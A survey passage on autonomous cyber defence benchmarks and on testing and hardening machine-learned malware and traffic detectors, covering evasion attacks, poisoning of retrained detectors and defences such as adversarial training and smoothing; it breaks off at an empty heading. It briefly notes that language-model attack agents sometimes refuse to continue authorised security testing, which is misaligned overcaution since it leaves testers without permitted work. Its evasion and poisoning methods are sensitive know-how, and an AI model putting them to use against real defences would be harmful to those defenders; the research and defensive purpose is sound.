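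In CAGE 2, according to Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, the reward at each step is

R = −0.1 × (h − 1) − s − restore − 10 × impact

Here h and s are the numbers of ordinary hosts and servers that the attacker fully controls. The formula subtracts one host because the defender can't evict the attacker from its starting point. Restore is 1 if the defender restores a machine, and impact is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. Restoring an ordinary host therefore reduces the defender's reward as much as leaving it under the attacker's control for ten steps, so restoring it helps mainly by stopping the attacker from moving on.

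All these weights are guesses, and a simpler reward may work better. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained defenders with several reward functions in two simulators, with 25 training runs for each setting. They compared the defenders by counting compromised machines, including those that the attacker took and the defender cleaned within one step, which ordinary scoring misses. In the simpler simulator, Yawning Titan, the reward that produced the best defenders on average was +1 when no machine was compromised, −1 when all were, and 0 otherwise. Defenders could also learn to use costly actions sparingly without being penalised for them. A reward that only punished total defeat produced the worst defenders, probably because it gave them feedback too rarely.

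### Simulators and what they add

CAGE 2 runs on CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym. CybORG's developers described a system that could also run its scenarios on virtual machines, but publicly released only the simulator, as *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response* (2024) points out. The CAGE challenges come from a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. In the first two, one agent defended a small company network, and the third involved a network of drones. CAGE 4, in 2024, divided a larger network among five defending agents. It also added simulated users whose work the defenders can disrupt, alerts that may be false, and actions that take several steps, such as restoring a machine, which takes five.

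Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, released in April 2021, trains attackers to take over machines in a simulated network by exploiting flaws or using stolen passwords. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (Walter, Ferguson-Walter and Ridley, 2021) added decoys, which look like real machines but can't be taken over, and honeypots, which can be taken over but contain only fake data. The attacker earned 1,000 points for a real machine and lost 100 for touching a fake one. Fakes near the attacker's entry point hindered it more than fakes near its target, and honeypots generally worked better than decoys. However, the simulation had no active defender to respond to the alerts, and the attacker learned from a 100-point penalty that no real intruder receives.

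FARLAND, built by MITRE and the US National Security Agency, provides many networks instead of one. Researchers write programs that randomly generate networks, users and attackers within set ranges, and the defender can work through tasks of increasing difficulty. FARLAND also includes attackers that try to mislead the defender as it learns.

### How the CAGE challenges were won

The CAGE 2 organisers tested each entry against three scripted attackers. B-line is given the network layout in advance and heads straight for the operational server, Meander explores one part of the network at a time, and Sleep does nothing, which exposes defenders that react to nonexistent threats. The organisers ran every combination of attacker and episode length 1,000 times.

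The winning CAGE 2 entry, from Cardiff University, had one policy trained against B-line, another against Meander, and a hand-written rule for choosing between them (*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2025). The winner of the first challenge also trained two specialists, but it learned how to choose between them (*Beyond CAGE*, 2022). The CAGE 2 runner-up let several groups of neural networks vote on each action. Over 100 steps, it lost 11 to 12 points against B-line, where the winner lost about 14, but it lost about 19 against Meander, where the winner lost under 17. The one entry that didn't use deep reinforcement learning scored lowest and was too slow to complete the evaluation.

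The winning entry mostly defended the network by analysing hosts and removing the attacker before it gained full control. The runner-up relied on decoys, which take the defender one step to set up and usually delay the attacker by at least two.

Specialist defenders with a selector to choose between them suit a contest whose only active attackers are two known scripts. Real defenders don't get a list of possible opponents, so the ranking is weak evidence of which design would work best outside the competition.

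The simulator also had bugs. In August 2022, a month after the deadline, the organisers fixed two of them, including one that made an exploit fail on two hosts. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) had to retrain the winning agent on the corrected version. *CybORG++* (2024) lists more bugs, including a decoy that the simulator treated as a different one, and says they probably influenced the defenders' strategies.

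According to Dudman and Bull, the best entries in CAGE 4 used hand-written rules or kept track of past observations and actions. Rice and colleagues have since audited the benchmark by rerunning its two reference defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Singh, Rathbun and colleagues developed H-MARL Expert in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber* (2024). KEEP lost about 191 points per episode and H-MARL Expert about 131, while a defender that did nothing lost 6,593. Both therefore prevent at least 97 percent of the damage, as the benchmark measures it.

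The comparison between KEEP and H-MARL Expert is less informative. CAGE 4 deducts one point for every attempt to restore a machine, a penalty missing from its published reward tables. This penalty accounts for 41 percent of KEEP's loss and, in the audit's paired runs, about 40 of the 51 points between the two defenders. So H-MARL Expert scores better mostly because it restores about 37 machines per episode, while KEEP restores 77.

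The simulator also ignores any order sent to an agent that is still busy with the previous one. It gives no error message and still deducts the penalty for an ignored restore. The standard observation doesn't include whether the agent is busy. KEEP and H-MARL Expert each have their own way of checking, and without its check, KEEP would lose another 100 points per episode.

Chance also affects the scores, because these policies choose actions at random with learned probabilities. A KEEP score averaged over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and the top two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard are only 4.65 points apart. Training adds more variation. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with some faults in its training code repaired, the results ranged from 190 to 317 points lost.

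### Training both sides

Only the defenders learn in the CAGE challenges. A defender that always trains against the same attacker gets no reward for preparing for anything that attacker doesn't do. In the two-route network from the previous section, a defender trained only against intruders on route A will learn to inspect machine a1 every time.

In co-training, the attacker learns too, and the two sides usually take turns. The defender trains against a frozen attacker, then the attacker trains against a frozen defender. In the two-route network, the attacker learns to switch to route B, the defender responds by always inspecting b1, and the attacker goes back to route A. Each new policy beats the opponent's last one, but neither side gets closer to the Nash equilibrium.

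Keeping a pool of past opponents can break the cycle. If each side trains against the average of everything the other has done so far, the share of time the defender has spent inspecting a1 approaches the equilibrium figure of 56 percent. This works in any two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies. But the defender's newest policy may still inspect only one machine, so the defender should deploy the mixture of all its past policies, which is the equilibrium.

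*PoolFlip* (2025) compares two ways of training a defender in a version of FlipIt, a game of stealthy takeovers. A defender trained against one opponent after another overfitted to those opponents and did worse against unseen attackers than one trained against a pool. Of the unseen attackers, the pool-trained defender did best against those whose timing was a multiple of the timing it had trained on. Training against a pool seems to prepare a defender for variations on known opponents, but not for a new kind of attack.

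The British consultancy Frazer-Nash (2024) measured the benefit of training against adaptive attackers through exploitability, which is how much an attacker gains by switching from its current methods to the best ones it can find against a particular defender. Exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50 in CAGE 2 and by 81 percent in another simulator, PrimAITE. True exploitability can't be below zero, because an attacker could always keep its current methods. The negative value means that the search failed to find a better attack, and a stronger search might have succeeded.

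Other experiments keep the defender fixed and improve only the attacker. *Trident* (2026) trained a language model of 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, to plan attacks. The model cut the performance of CAGE 4 defenders by 628 percent on average, meaning their losses grew several times over, and removed more than 99 percent of the defender's reward in a simulator called CyberWheel. Rice and colleagues did similar damage without training by adjusting the standard CAGE 4 attacker by hand so that it gained full control faster, returned more often to machines it already held and spent more time disrupting services. KEEP's loss rose from 187 to 1,116 points and H-MARL Expert's from 136 to 843.

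Part of that increase comes from the attacker doing more harm with each machine, which would hurt any defender. But judging by the paper's figures, a defender that knew exactly which hosts the attacker controlled and followed a simple rule would have lost only about 275 points. Most of the damage was therefore avoidable, at least with that knowledge.

Further training against the harsher attacker helped surprisingly little. Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training against it in three separate runs, which recovered about 26, 72 and 109 of the 928 extra points lost. Longer training might do better, but these results suggest that a defender won't necessarily cope with a new attacker even after practising against it.

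Training a defender against several attackers doesn't necessarily make it worse against each one. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* found one case in which a defender trained on two attackers, including Meander, did slightly better against Meander than one trained on Meander alone. Kiely and colleagues expected a policy trained on several attackers to do worse against each of them than a specialist would.

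*GPT-Red* (2026) also offers evidence for co-training, though from outside network defence. It trained language models to attack and defend against one another, and attackers that kept learning produced more robust defenders than frozen attackers did. But making a language model robust is a different task from defending a network, where the defender sees only part of the network and its actions carry penalties.

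### Is network defence a game?

*Network Defense is Not a Game* (Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley, 2021) objects to training on one network with one set of rules. The paper contrasts networks with games, where reinforcement learning has succeeded and an agent can practise under the same rules until it wins. Networks gain and lose machines, their users need different services at different times, and attackers change their methods and can also target the defender's learning process. A high score in one fixed setting therefore doesn't show where a policy will stop working.

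One proposal is to define the task as a probability distribution over networks, users and attackers, and to train and test defenders on samples from it. The distribution must be limited, because no agent could learn to handle every imaginable network. A researcher can then say which conditions a defender has mastered.

*Prospective Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Active Cyber Defence* (Dhir, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point by comparing network defence with chess and Pac-Man. Chess players agree on the rules, and even Pac-Man and the ghosts, who win in different ways, can move in only four directions. An intruder need not follow any rules or even behave consistently.

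Molina-Markham and colleagues support their argument with an experiment in FARLAND. A defender of a ten-node network could isolate suspicious machines or move them to a fake network. Against an ordinary data thief, the best learning algorithm learned to let the thief steal fake data. The researchers then made the thief mix in actions that ordinary users also take. This deceptive thief stole the real data most of the time, and the defender failed to learn a suitable policy even when it trained against it. So the problem may go beyond overfitting, because training on the right distribution won't help if the defender can't tell an intruder from a user.

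The title overstates the argument, because a collection of games with a probability attached to each is itself a game, much like the Bayesian games in the previous section. The practical disagreement is over what to train and test on, and the early evidence on that question supported Molina-Markham and colleagues. *Beyond CAGE* tested defenders on unfamiliar network layouts in 2022 and found that their performance dropped significantly, according to *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026).

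Older defenders used neural networks with a fixed number of inputs and outputs for each host, so adding a single computer meant retraining. Many newer defenders use graph neural networks, which apply the same calculation to every host and its connections, so they can handle computer networks of any size.

Dudman and Bull used this method to build TERLA, which chooses general actions such as "re-image the most compromised host", while a fixed rule finds the host. A single TERLA policy, copied to all five parts of the CAGE 4 network, lost 2,048 points per episode. Separate TERLA policies for each part lost 2,773, and ordinary PPO agents lost 2,825. The shared policy probably did better because it learned from all five parts.

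This is progress on handling differences in size, but the policy had already trained on the same five parts of the network. TERLA's loss was also more than ten times KEEP's. Flexibility alone doesn't explain the gap, because KEEP also uses a graph network.

*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) varied the network size from 16 to 61 hosts, as well as the attackers' strategies. Adjusting the trained policy's choices during use worked at every size, but building the same preferences into the reward during training failed on the larger networks.

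Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, tested graph-based defenders on 37 virtual machines. Removing some of three chosen machines did not significantly change the defenders' results, but this was an easy test because one of the two attack strategies did not involve those machines. The attacker's strategy affected every defender's results more than any other factor, and simulated users often affected them too. Recent work has thus partly answered the objection about changing networks, but not the one about changing opponents.

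### From simulation to real machines

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) divides the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network, with its users and attackers, and a real one. The modelling gap arises when designers translate a network into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. A perfect copy of a network closes the first gap, but the agent can still fail because its observations leave out something important or its reward has the wrong weights.

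Both gaps appear in the experiment by Nyberg and colleagues. They trained two versions of a defender in a simulator, one with false alerts added, and tested both on the virtual machines. An automated attacker had two hours in each run, and the defender could shut machines down or cut them off from the network. The attacker explored widely in some runs and was guided towards a payroll machine in others. The table gives the average total cost in runs with simulated users, where lower figures are better.

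| Defender | Exploring attacker | Guided attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Hand-written rule that acts on every alert | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Trained policy | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Policy trained with false alerts | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 |

The policy trained with false alerts beat the hand-written rule against both attackers. But against the guided attacker, all the automated defenders did worse than no defence, mainly because they shut down or isolated machines in response to harmless activity. The simulator gave each attack step a 1 percent chance of a false alert, while the rate on the virtual machines was about 3.3 percent when users were present. Training with more realistic noise seems an obvious improvement to try.

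People did far better than the automated defenders, although only five took part. Even they scored slightly worse than no defence against the guided attacker. Similarly, in the small reward function above, a high weight on availability makes doing nothing the best response to a mild attacker. By the paper's figures, attack damage would have to count for about 3.4 times as much for the better trained policy to beat doing nothing against the guided attacker with users present.

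In 2024, Frazer-Nash reported that autonomous defence was feasible on representative "real" networks. The later test supports that in a limited sense, since policies trained in a simulator worked on real software and stopped attacks. However, they caused too much disruption to be useful. The other tests on virtual machines that Nyberg and colleagues found all had fewer than ten hosts.

Trained attackers face the same difficulty, even when they only move from one simulator to another. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained an attacker in CyberWheel and tested it in NetSecGame without retraining. With observations and actions matched by hand, it won 99.1 percent of the time in CyberWheel and 47.4 percent in NetSecGame. With an extra step that learned to align the two simulators' data, the rates were 60.5 and 45.2 percent. The much smaller gap that Saika and colleagues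 emphasise came entirely from the attacker doing worse in CyberWheel, since its win rate in NetSecGame did not rise. The same step did help in a move to CyberBattleSim, where it raised the win rate from 0 to 100 percent over 20 episodes.

### Trained policies and language-model agents

Trained policies are small and quick. The defenders in the test on virtual machines ran on an ordinary computer without a separate graphics card. Hicks and colleagues think the main advantage of trained policies is that they learn from results alone, not from people's existing beliefs about defence, which attackers often exploit. However, a trained policy provides no explanation for its choices. Nyberg and colleagues tried to imitate one of their policies with a readable decision tree, but the tree didn't fully represent it.

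Saika and colleagues note that agents built on language models can deal with unfamiliar situations without retraining. These agents can also use ordinary security tools, but they are less predictable. An attacking agent may carry out several steps and then refuse to continue, which is a problem in authorised security testing.

Language models can also handle a simulator badly. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) combined language-model and trained defenders in CAGE 4. Rice and colleagues point out that in 101 of its 499 recorded decisions in one episode, the language-model agent noted that a decoy was still being set up but ordered an analysis anyway. The simulator ignores such orders. The experimenters had given the agent no option to wait, so this was at least partly their doing.

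The two methods can also be combined. *Trident*'s attacker is a language model trained to plan through reinforcement learning, and it learned on its own to avoid decoys. Defenders could also combine them, using a language model to interpret an unfamiliar network and a trained policy for quick, routine responses. These defenders would need testing against attackers that adapt, as in the live matches between language-model agents on cyber ranges.

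## Testing and hardening a machine-learned detector

A defending agent can respond only to what it notices, and false alerts can lead it to shut down healthy machines, as happened in tests by Nyberg and colleagues. Many alerts on real networks come from machine-learned detectors. Anyone relying on one needs to know how often it misses attacks, how often it flags harmless activity, and how both rates change when an attacker works against it.

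Most of the research concerns static malware detectors, which classify a file without running it. Software first converts the file into a list of numbers called features. On Android, for instance, one feature might be 1 if an app asks for permission to send text messages and 0 if it doesn't. A trained model turns the features into a score, and the detector flags every file that scores above a threshold.

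### Evasion as a constrained search

An attacker who wants to get a malicious file z past the detector looks for a change T that solves this problem:

minimise cost(T), subject to two conditions: the detector marks T(z) as harmless, and T(z) still runs and does the same harm as z

The attacker's effort might be measured by the number of edits, the amount of added data, or the number of versions submitted before one passes. Evading the detector is harder than fooling an image classifier because the altered program must still work. A small change to a program often breaks it, whereas almost any change to a picture's pixels gives another valid picture.

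*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses four requirements that Pierazzi and colleagues set out in 2020 for a change an attacker makes to evade a detector. The attacker must be able to make the change in practice, the malicious behaviour must survive, the result should look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive any clean-up the defender applies before classification.

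### Changing the features or changing the file

A researcher can skip most of this work by editing the features directly, which is called a feature-space attack, but the new list of numbers may not correspond to any working program. Changing a 0 to a 1 means adding something to the app, which is usually possible, but changing a 1 to a 0 can mean removing code that the malware needs. Real edits also have side effects, because added code changes every feature it touches, not just the one the attacker meant to change. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) concludes that feature-space success rates systematically overestimate what attackers can achieve.

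Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tried both kinds of attack on one Windows detector, which converts programs into images. A feature-space attack that slightly changed the pixel values succeeded every time. MalGuise, which modifies real programs and is designed to keep them working, succeeded about 13 percent of the time. Part of the gap arose because the feature-space attacker had full access to the model, while MalGuise received only its scores. Attacks on real files can still be effective, since MalGuise got past an older detector more than 90 percent of the time.

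An attacker can fool a detector even when very few features are safe to change. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) treats only 17 of 2,381 Windows features as safe to change, yet changing just those 17 fooled a simple classifier between 78 and 100 percent of the time, depending on how large the changes could be.

### How to run the test

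The tester should begin by stating what the attacker knows and how many tries it gets, because a claim of "black-box evasion" means little without these details. A white-box attacker has the whole model, while a black-box attacker can only submit files and receive either a score or just a verdict. McFadden and colleagues allow 20 submissions per file and return only the verdict. Their attacker practises on a substitute detector, and its success rate falls from 96.6 to 73.0 percent when the substitute differs from the target in design, features and training period.

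The tester should fix the false positive rate before comparing detectors, because lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate. Li and colleagues report results at false positive rates of 0.5, 1 and 2 percent, which they call typical for malware detectors.

Even these rates can be too high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector catches 99 percent of malicious files and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, and a company scans a million files a day.

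| Share of files that are malicious | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |

A detector that catches nearly all malware and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless files looks excellent on a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless files. If one file in a thousand is malicious, about ten out of eleven of its alerts are false. Raising the alert threshold to cut the false positive rate to 0.1 percent would make about half the alerts correct, but the detector would miss more malware. Plain accuracy is even more misleading, because a detector that never flags anything is right 99.9 percent of the time at this ratio.

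Many papers report the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught and the share of alerts that are correct, and is low if either is low. The invented detector scores 99 percent on the balanced files but about 17 percent when one file in a thousand is malware. F1 scores are therefore not comparable between test sets with different proportions of malware.

The tester then measures detection with and without the attack. Papers usually report the attack success rate, the share of previously detected malware that passes after alteration. This leaves out malware that the detector missed before alteration. If detector A catches 95 percent of ordinary malware and an attack succeeds on 40 percent of that, A still catches 57 percent of all the malware. If detector B catches only 60 percent and the attack succeeds on 10 percent of that, B still catches 54 percent. B looks far more robust by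 attack success rate, although it catches slightly less malware under attack than A does.

Attack success rates are also hard to compare because detectors differ in which malware they catch. Li and colleagues therefore test their attacks only on malware that all nine of their detectors caught. This restriction makes the comparison fair, but it leaves as few as 54 files in one month. Those are the files the detectors classified most confidently, so ordinary malware may be easier to disguise.

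Testers also have to run the altered files. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, attacked 11 antivirus products and checked whether 48 altered programs still worked. Their own method kept 44 working and MalGuise kept 39, although MalGuise was designed to preserve every program's function. The paper reports an evasion rate of 83.8 percent. If 44 in 48 programs still worked across the full test, about 77 percent would both evade detection and work.

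Finally, the test files should be newer than the training files. A random split lets the detector train on malware from the same period as the test, which a detector in real use cannot do. The seven Android detectors in *REPLICANT* had an average F1 of 80.4 in their first month of use, but 26.7 over three years without updates, even without attacks. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, give one reason: 85 percent of the distinct feature names in their later data never appeared in the training year.

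The rule for labelling apps as malware also affects an attack's success rate. Researchers often count an app as malware if a minimum number of antivirus engines on the scanning service VirusTotal flag it. When McFadden and colleagues raised that minimum from two to four, the success rate of the same attack rose from 78.8 to 94.1 percent.

### From MalGAN to commercial antivirus

Hiding malicious content among harmless content is an old idea. Herzog and colleagues recount that more than twenty years ago, Lowd and Meek got spam past filters by adding words typical of legitimate email. In 2017 and 2018, researchers began to train models to choose the additions. MalGAN trained a neural network to add features until an imitation of the target detector marked the malware as harmless. *Learning to Look Benign* (Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues, 2026) notes that MalGAN's creators never demonstrated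 how to turn the new features into real Windows programs. Gym-Malware instead used reinforcement learning to edit real program files in ways meant to keep them working.

Dautartas and colleagues add entries to a program's list of the Windows functions it uses, without removing any. Their detector caught 87.5 percent of malware before the attack and 30 percent after 20 well-chosen additions, though results varied a lot between runs. The choice of functions mattered far more than their number. Twenty random additions left detection at 87 percent, and adding the 20 functions most common in the chosen type of harmless software cut it only to 69 percent. When they submitted real altered files to VirusTotal, the number of engines that flagged them fell by 54.5 percent on average, so nearly half of the engines that had flagged a file would still catch it.

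*Breaking the Black Box* tested ten commercial products, including Windows Defender and Kaspersky, and the open-source ClamAV. The attacker could scan any number of files but received only verdicts. For 93 percent of the malware samples, a product's verdict depended on fewer than 20 points in the file. A model trained to predict these points let the attacker alter only the relevant regions. The altered malware evaded ClamAV 75 percent of the time and DrWeb 92 percent, and the average evasion rate was 83.8 percent. GAMMA, an attack that mainly adds harmless content, averaged 9.4 percent, and MalGuise averaged 20.9 percent.

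The gap suggests that these products still rely heavily on fixed patterns, because harmless additions can outweigh malicious evidence in a model that adds up a score but leave a fixed pattern in place. The test covered only static scanning, and antivirus products also watch what programs do when they run, so the 83.8 percent is not the share of malware that would have succeeded on a protected computer.

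The attack can also make harmless programs look malicious. When Yang, Wang and colleagues inserted the same kinds of regions into harmless programs, nine of the 11 products raised false alarms, on 81 percent of the programs on average. An attacker could use this to make a defender block its own software. After seven months of updates, the imitation models still agreed with seven of the products on about 96 percent of files.

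REPLICANT treats evading Android malware detectors as a reinforcement-learning problem, like those in the previous section. At each step, the policy either submits the malicious app or adds one of several thousand code fragments taken from harmless apps. It loses a point for every fragment and every detection, and earns a large reward when the app passes. Across seven detectors, three feature sets and all combinations of substitute and target, the attack got 78.8 percent of malware through within 20 submissions.

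McFadden and colleagues also tested a version of REPLICANT that chose at random what to add and when to submit. It succeeded 59.4 percent of the time, about as often as two earlier attacks that used the same fragments (61.5 and 56.6 percent). Most of REPLICANT's success therefore comes from the fragments and the 20 tries, and learning adds about 19 percentage points. The comparison puts the earlier attacks at somewhat of a disadvantage, because they are designed to use scores from the real target but here had to use scores from a substitute.

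REPLICANT's learned policy transfers well to new targets. When the attacker prepared files that fooled the substitute and sent them to the target, 43.3 percent evaded detection. Letting the policy continue against the target, using its verdicts, raised this to 78.8 percent. Blocking known evasive files would do little to stop such an attacker.

### Network traffic

Intrusion detectors often classify flows. A flow summarises a conversation between two machines, using features such as its duration and the number of packets in each direction. An attacker can change only the packets it sends, but the other machine's replies also affect the features. The attacker also has to choose each packet before it knows how the conversation will end.

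*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes an attack by Tan and colleagues that stays within these limits. The attack predicts a flow's features while the flow is still running and chooses among permitted changes to outgoing packets. It evaded detection at least 64.2 percent of the time against most of the classifiers tested. Several related attacks work without querying the target, but they need training data that resembles the victim's traffic, which an outsider may not have.

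Many studies still change the features computed from traffic rather than the traffic itself. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) lets the attacker alter 23 of 29 flow features, with rules to keep the values sensible, such as requiring whole numbers of packets. These rules don't guarantee that anyone could send traffic with those features. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) keeps its changes small and argues that an attacker could plausibly make them, but doesn't test this. Nassiri (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, handles this better by treating such results as weaknesses of the model, not as evidence that attackers could produce the traffic.

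*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) examines an attack that alters the gaps between packets. The attack became less effective as soon as the researchers saved the altered traffic as an ordinary packet recording and read it back in. They also built two detectors for this attack. Both use packet timing because that is what the attack changes, so an attack on other features might well get past them.

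*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026) presents a method that generates valid traffic for networks of connected devices and evades the detector with high probability, without inside knowledge of it. The proposed defence is a separate layer that detected most of the altered traffic. This layer leaves the original detector's performance unchanged but can raise its own false alarms, so a fair test has to count the alerts from both.

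### Poisoning the tools that watch for change

Because malware changes, defenders have to retrain their detectors. Retraining gives attackers another method of attack, poisoning, which means corrupting the data from which a detector or agent learns. Some defenders use a drift detector, a second model that picks out the files least like the training data. Analysts examine those files, block any malware among them and add them to the next training set.

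When analysts also inspect files, an attacker has to fool the classifier and avoid the analysts' attention. Yang, Lie and Papernot tested this with analysts who could inspect 500 files a month, out of about 6,200 Windows files or 4,100 Android apps. The attacker knew a tenth of the training data. Against the classifier alone, bigger changes to the Windows malware worked better. With a drift detector called CADE, the attack could succeed less often once the changes became large, because the altered files looked unlike anything in the training data. Another drift detector, Transcendent, gave much less protection when it relied on the classifier's own internal representation of files.

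In the poisoning attack, the attacker added a fixed pattern to harmless files. The defender correctly labelled these files as harmless, and the retrained classifier learned to treat the pattern as a sign that a file was harmless. It then classified malware with the same pattern as harmless too. In the Windows data, 100 poisoned files were enough to fool the classifier every time, although the original training set had about 22,000 files.

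Poisoning more files could make the attack less successful against the classifier and drift detector together. CADE's model has to tell individual files apart, and when the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000, a small model placed files with the pattern about twice as far from the typical harmless file. Their average distance rose from 1.15 to 2.33. With a larger model, it didn't grow. The increase is more a lucky side effect than a defence, since an attacker can poison fewer files. The experiment also favoured the attacker in that every file added in retraining was poisoned.

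### Adversarial training and REPLICANT's closed loop

The most common defence is to train the detector on evasive malware with the correct label. In mathematical terms, adversarial training looks for

min over detectors of [ average over files of ( max over permitted changes of the detector's error ) ]

For each file, the inner step finds the change that does the most damage, and the outer step adjusts the detector to reduce that damage. This is a minimax problem, like Cut-the-Rope, and its solution protects only against the changes that the inner step can make.

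McFadden and colleagues turn REPLICANT into a loop of 15 rounds. In each round, a new attacker with full access trains against the current detector. Every distinct evasive app it finds during training goes into the detector's training set, and the detector trains again. Evasive apps from earlier rounds stay in the set, so the detector also keeps training against past attackers, much like co-training with a pool of opponents. For comparison, McFadden and colleagues run the same loop with APG, an older attack that always adds whichever fragment lowers the score most.

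| Attack used for hardening | Success of REPLICANT's attack | Success of APG's attack | F1 in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% | 77.3 |
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% | 74.8 |

Hardening detectors with REPLICANT protected them against both REPLICANT and APG, an attack they hadn't trained on. APG makes the same choices every time, so its evasive apps are too similar for a detector to learn much from them. REPLICANT tries many ways to evade detection while it learns, and the detector trains on all of them. Protection was weaker in some cases than on average. APG still evaded one hardened detector, HCC, 51.2 percent of the time.

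Hardening lowered F1 in the first month by 5.6 points, from 80.4, and one detector lost almost 18 points. Over three years, average F1 rose slightly, from 26.7 to 29.5, probably because the evasive variants resembled some later malware.

The most important result is that hardened detectors were much easier to evade with new code fragments. McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors with only half of the fragments. REPLICANT's attack succeeded 8.7 percent of the time when it had the same half, and 91.3 percent of the time when it had all of them. A real attacker isn't limited to the defender's collection, so the 9.9 percent in the table measures resistance to one set of changes and shouldn't be read as a forecast for real use.

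Hardening can also wear off. In a further experiment, some detectors received 400 newly labelled apps every month:

| Detector | Average F1 over three years | Success of REPLICANT's attack |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Hardened, no updates | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Hardened, then monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Monthly updates with new evasive versions | 49.0 | 0.6% |

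Ordinary updates keep a detector current but gradually undo the hardening. Adding evasive versions of each month's malware solves this and lowers F1 by less than one point. The attackers in this experiment kept the policies they had learned at the start, which is a much easier test for the detector than an attacker that trains against its latest version. It would be worth repeating the experiment with attackers that retrain and collect new fragments each month.

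Li and colleagues found that training a detector against feature-space attacks doesn't reliably protect it from attacks on real files, or the other way round. Their best training against the pixel attack, which works in feature space, cut its success from 100 percent to a few percent but didn't reliably help against MalGuise, which alters real files. Training against MalGuise cut that attack's success from 13 to about 5 percent, but the pixel attack still worked every time. Protection could also fail against a stronger version of the same attack. At a 2 percent false positive rate, a detector trained on small pixel changes missed 70 percent of malware with larger changes, while one trained on the larger changes missed 9 percent.

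Withstanding white-box attacks guarantees that a model will resist weaker black-box ones only if both attackers can make the same changes. *Categorical Robustness Assessment* argues that the guarantee always holds, but in tests by Li and colleagues, detectors that withstood a white-box attack on features gained no reliable protection against a black-box attack on real programs.

Training on MalGuise versions of recent malware took about three times as long as ordinary training and hardly affected detection of unaltered malware. Altering the older malware as well lowered the attack success rate only slightly further, to about 3 percent, but it made the process 77 times slower and cut detection of unaltered malware by 32 to 44 percent.

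A success rate also does not measure how long a defence holds. *Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022) models attacker and defender as agents that take turns, and counts the rounds until the attacker wins. Ordinary image classifiers lasted about 2 rounds and adversarially trained ones about 8. Switching at random between three adversarially trained models raised this to nearly 10. These defences reduced accuracy on ordinary images by about 10 to 15 points.

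Ares allows both sides to learn, but in these experiments the attacker followed a fixed algorithm and the defender switched models at random. The experiments also used small photographs, so the attacker didn't have to keep a program working, as it would with malware. Still, the number of rounds before the defence fails is a useful measure for malware detectors. Six extra rounds help a lot if the defender notices repeated attempts and blocks their source, but very little otherwise.

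### Certified smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee against an attack nobody has tried. Ahmed and colleagues explain that certified defences do give a guarantee, but only for changes up to a set size. Smoothing, one such defence, gets its guarantee by classifying many partial or randomly altered versions of a file and taking a vote.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, software cuts a file into 100 blocks, and a model classifies each block separately, 80 as malicious and 20 as harmless. An attacker who rewrites 29 blocks, however cleverly, can change at most 29 votes. That leaves at least 51 malicious votes against 49, so the detector still flags the file. The gain is therefore the amount of change that the guarantee covers, here 29 blocks, rather than a lower success rate for one particular attack.

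The guarantee no longer holds once the attacker alters a thirtieth block. This simple version also doesn't cover additions. If the attacker appends 61 harmless blocks, the vote becomes 81 to 80 in favour of harmless. A guarantee against additions needs a different voting scheme. Voting can also reduce ordinary accuracy, because malware with malicious code in only a few blocks may be classified as harmless even if the attacker hasn't altered it to evade detection.

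The voting in smoothing defences takes time. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) puts the computation needed for existing smoothing defences at 4 to 22 times that of an undefended detector, and for adversarial training at 8 to 12 times. The paper's comparison treats the two alike, although adversarial training slows only the training, while smoothing slows every scan.

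Chaudhary and Doppalpudi propose a less computationally demanding defence that takes extra care only with files the model is unsure about. It needs 1.76 times the computation, loses 0.4 points of accuracy and holds attack success to between 31 and 37 percent. But it has no certificate, and they tested it with feature-space attacks, so its performance against altered programs is still unknown.

### Monotone detectors

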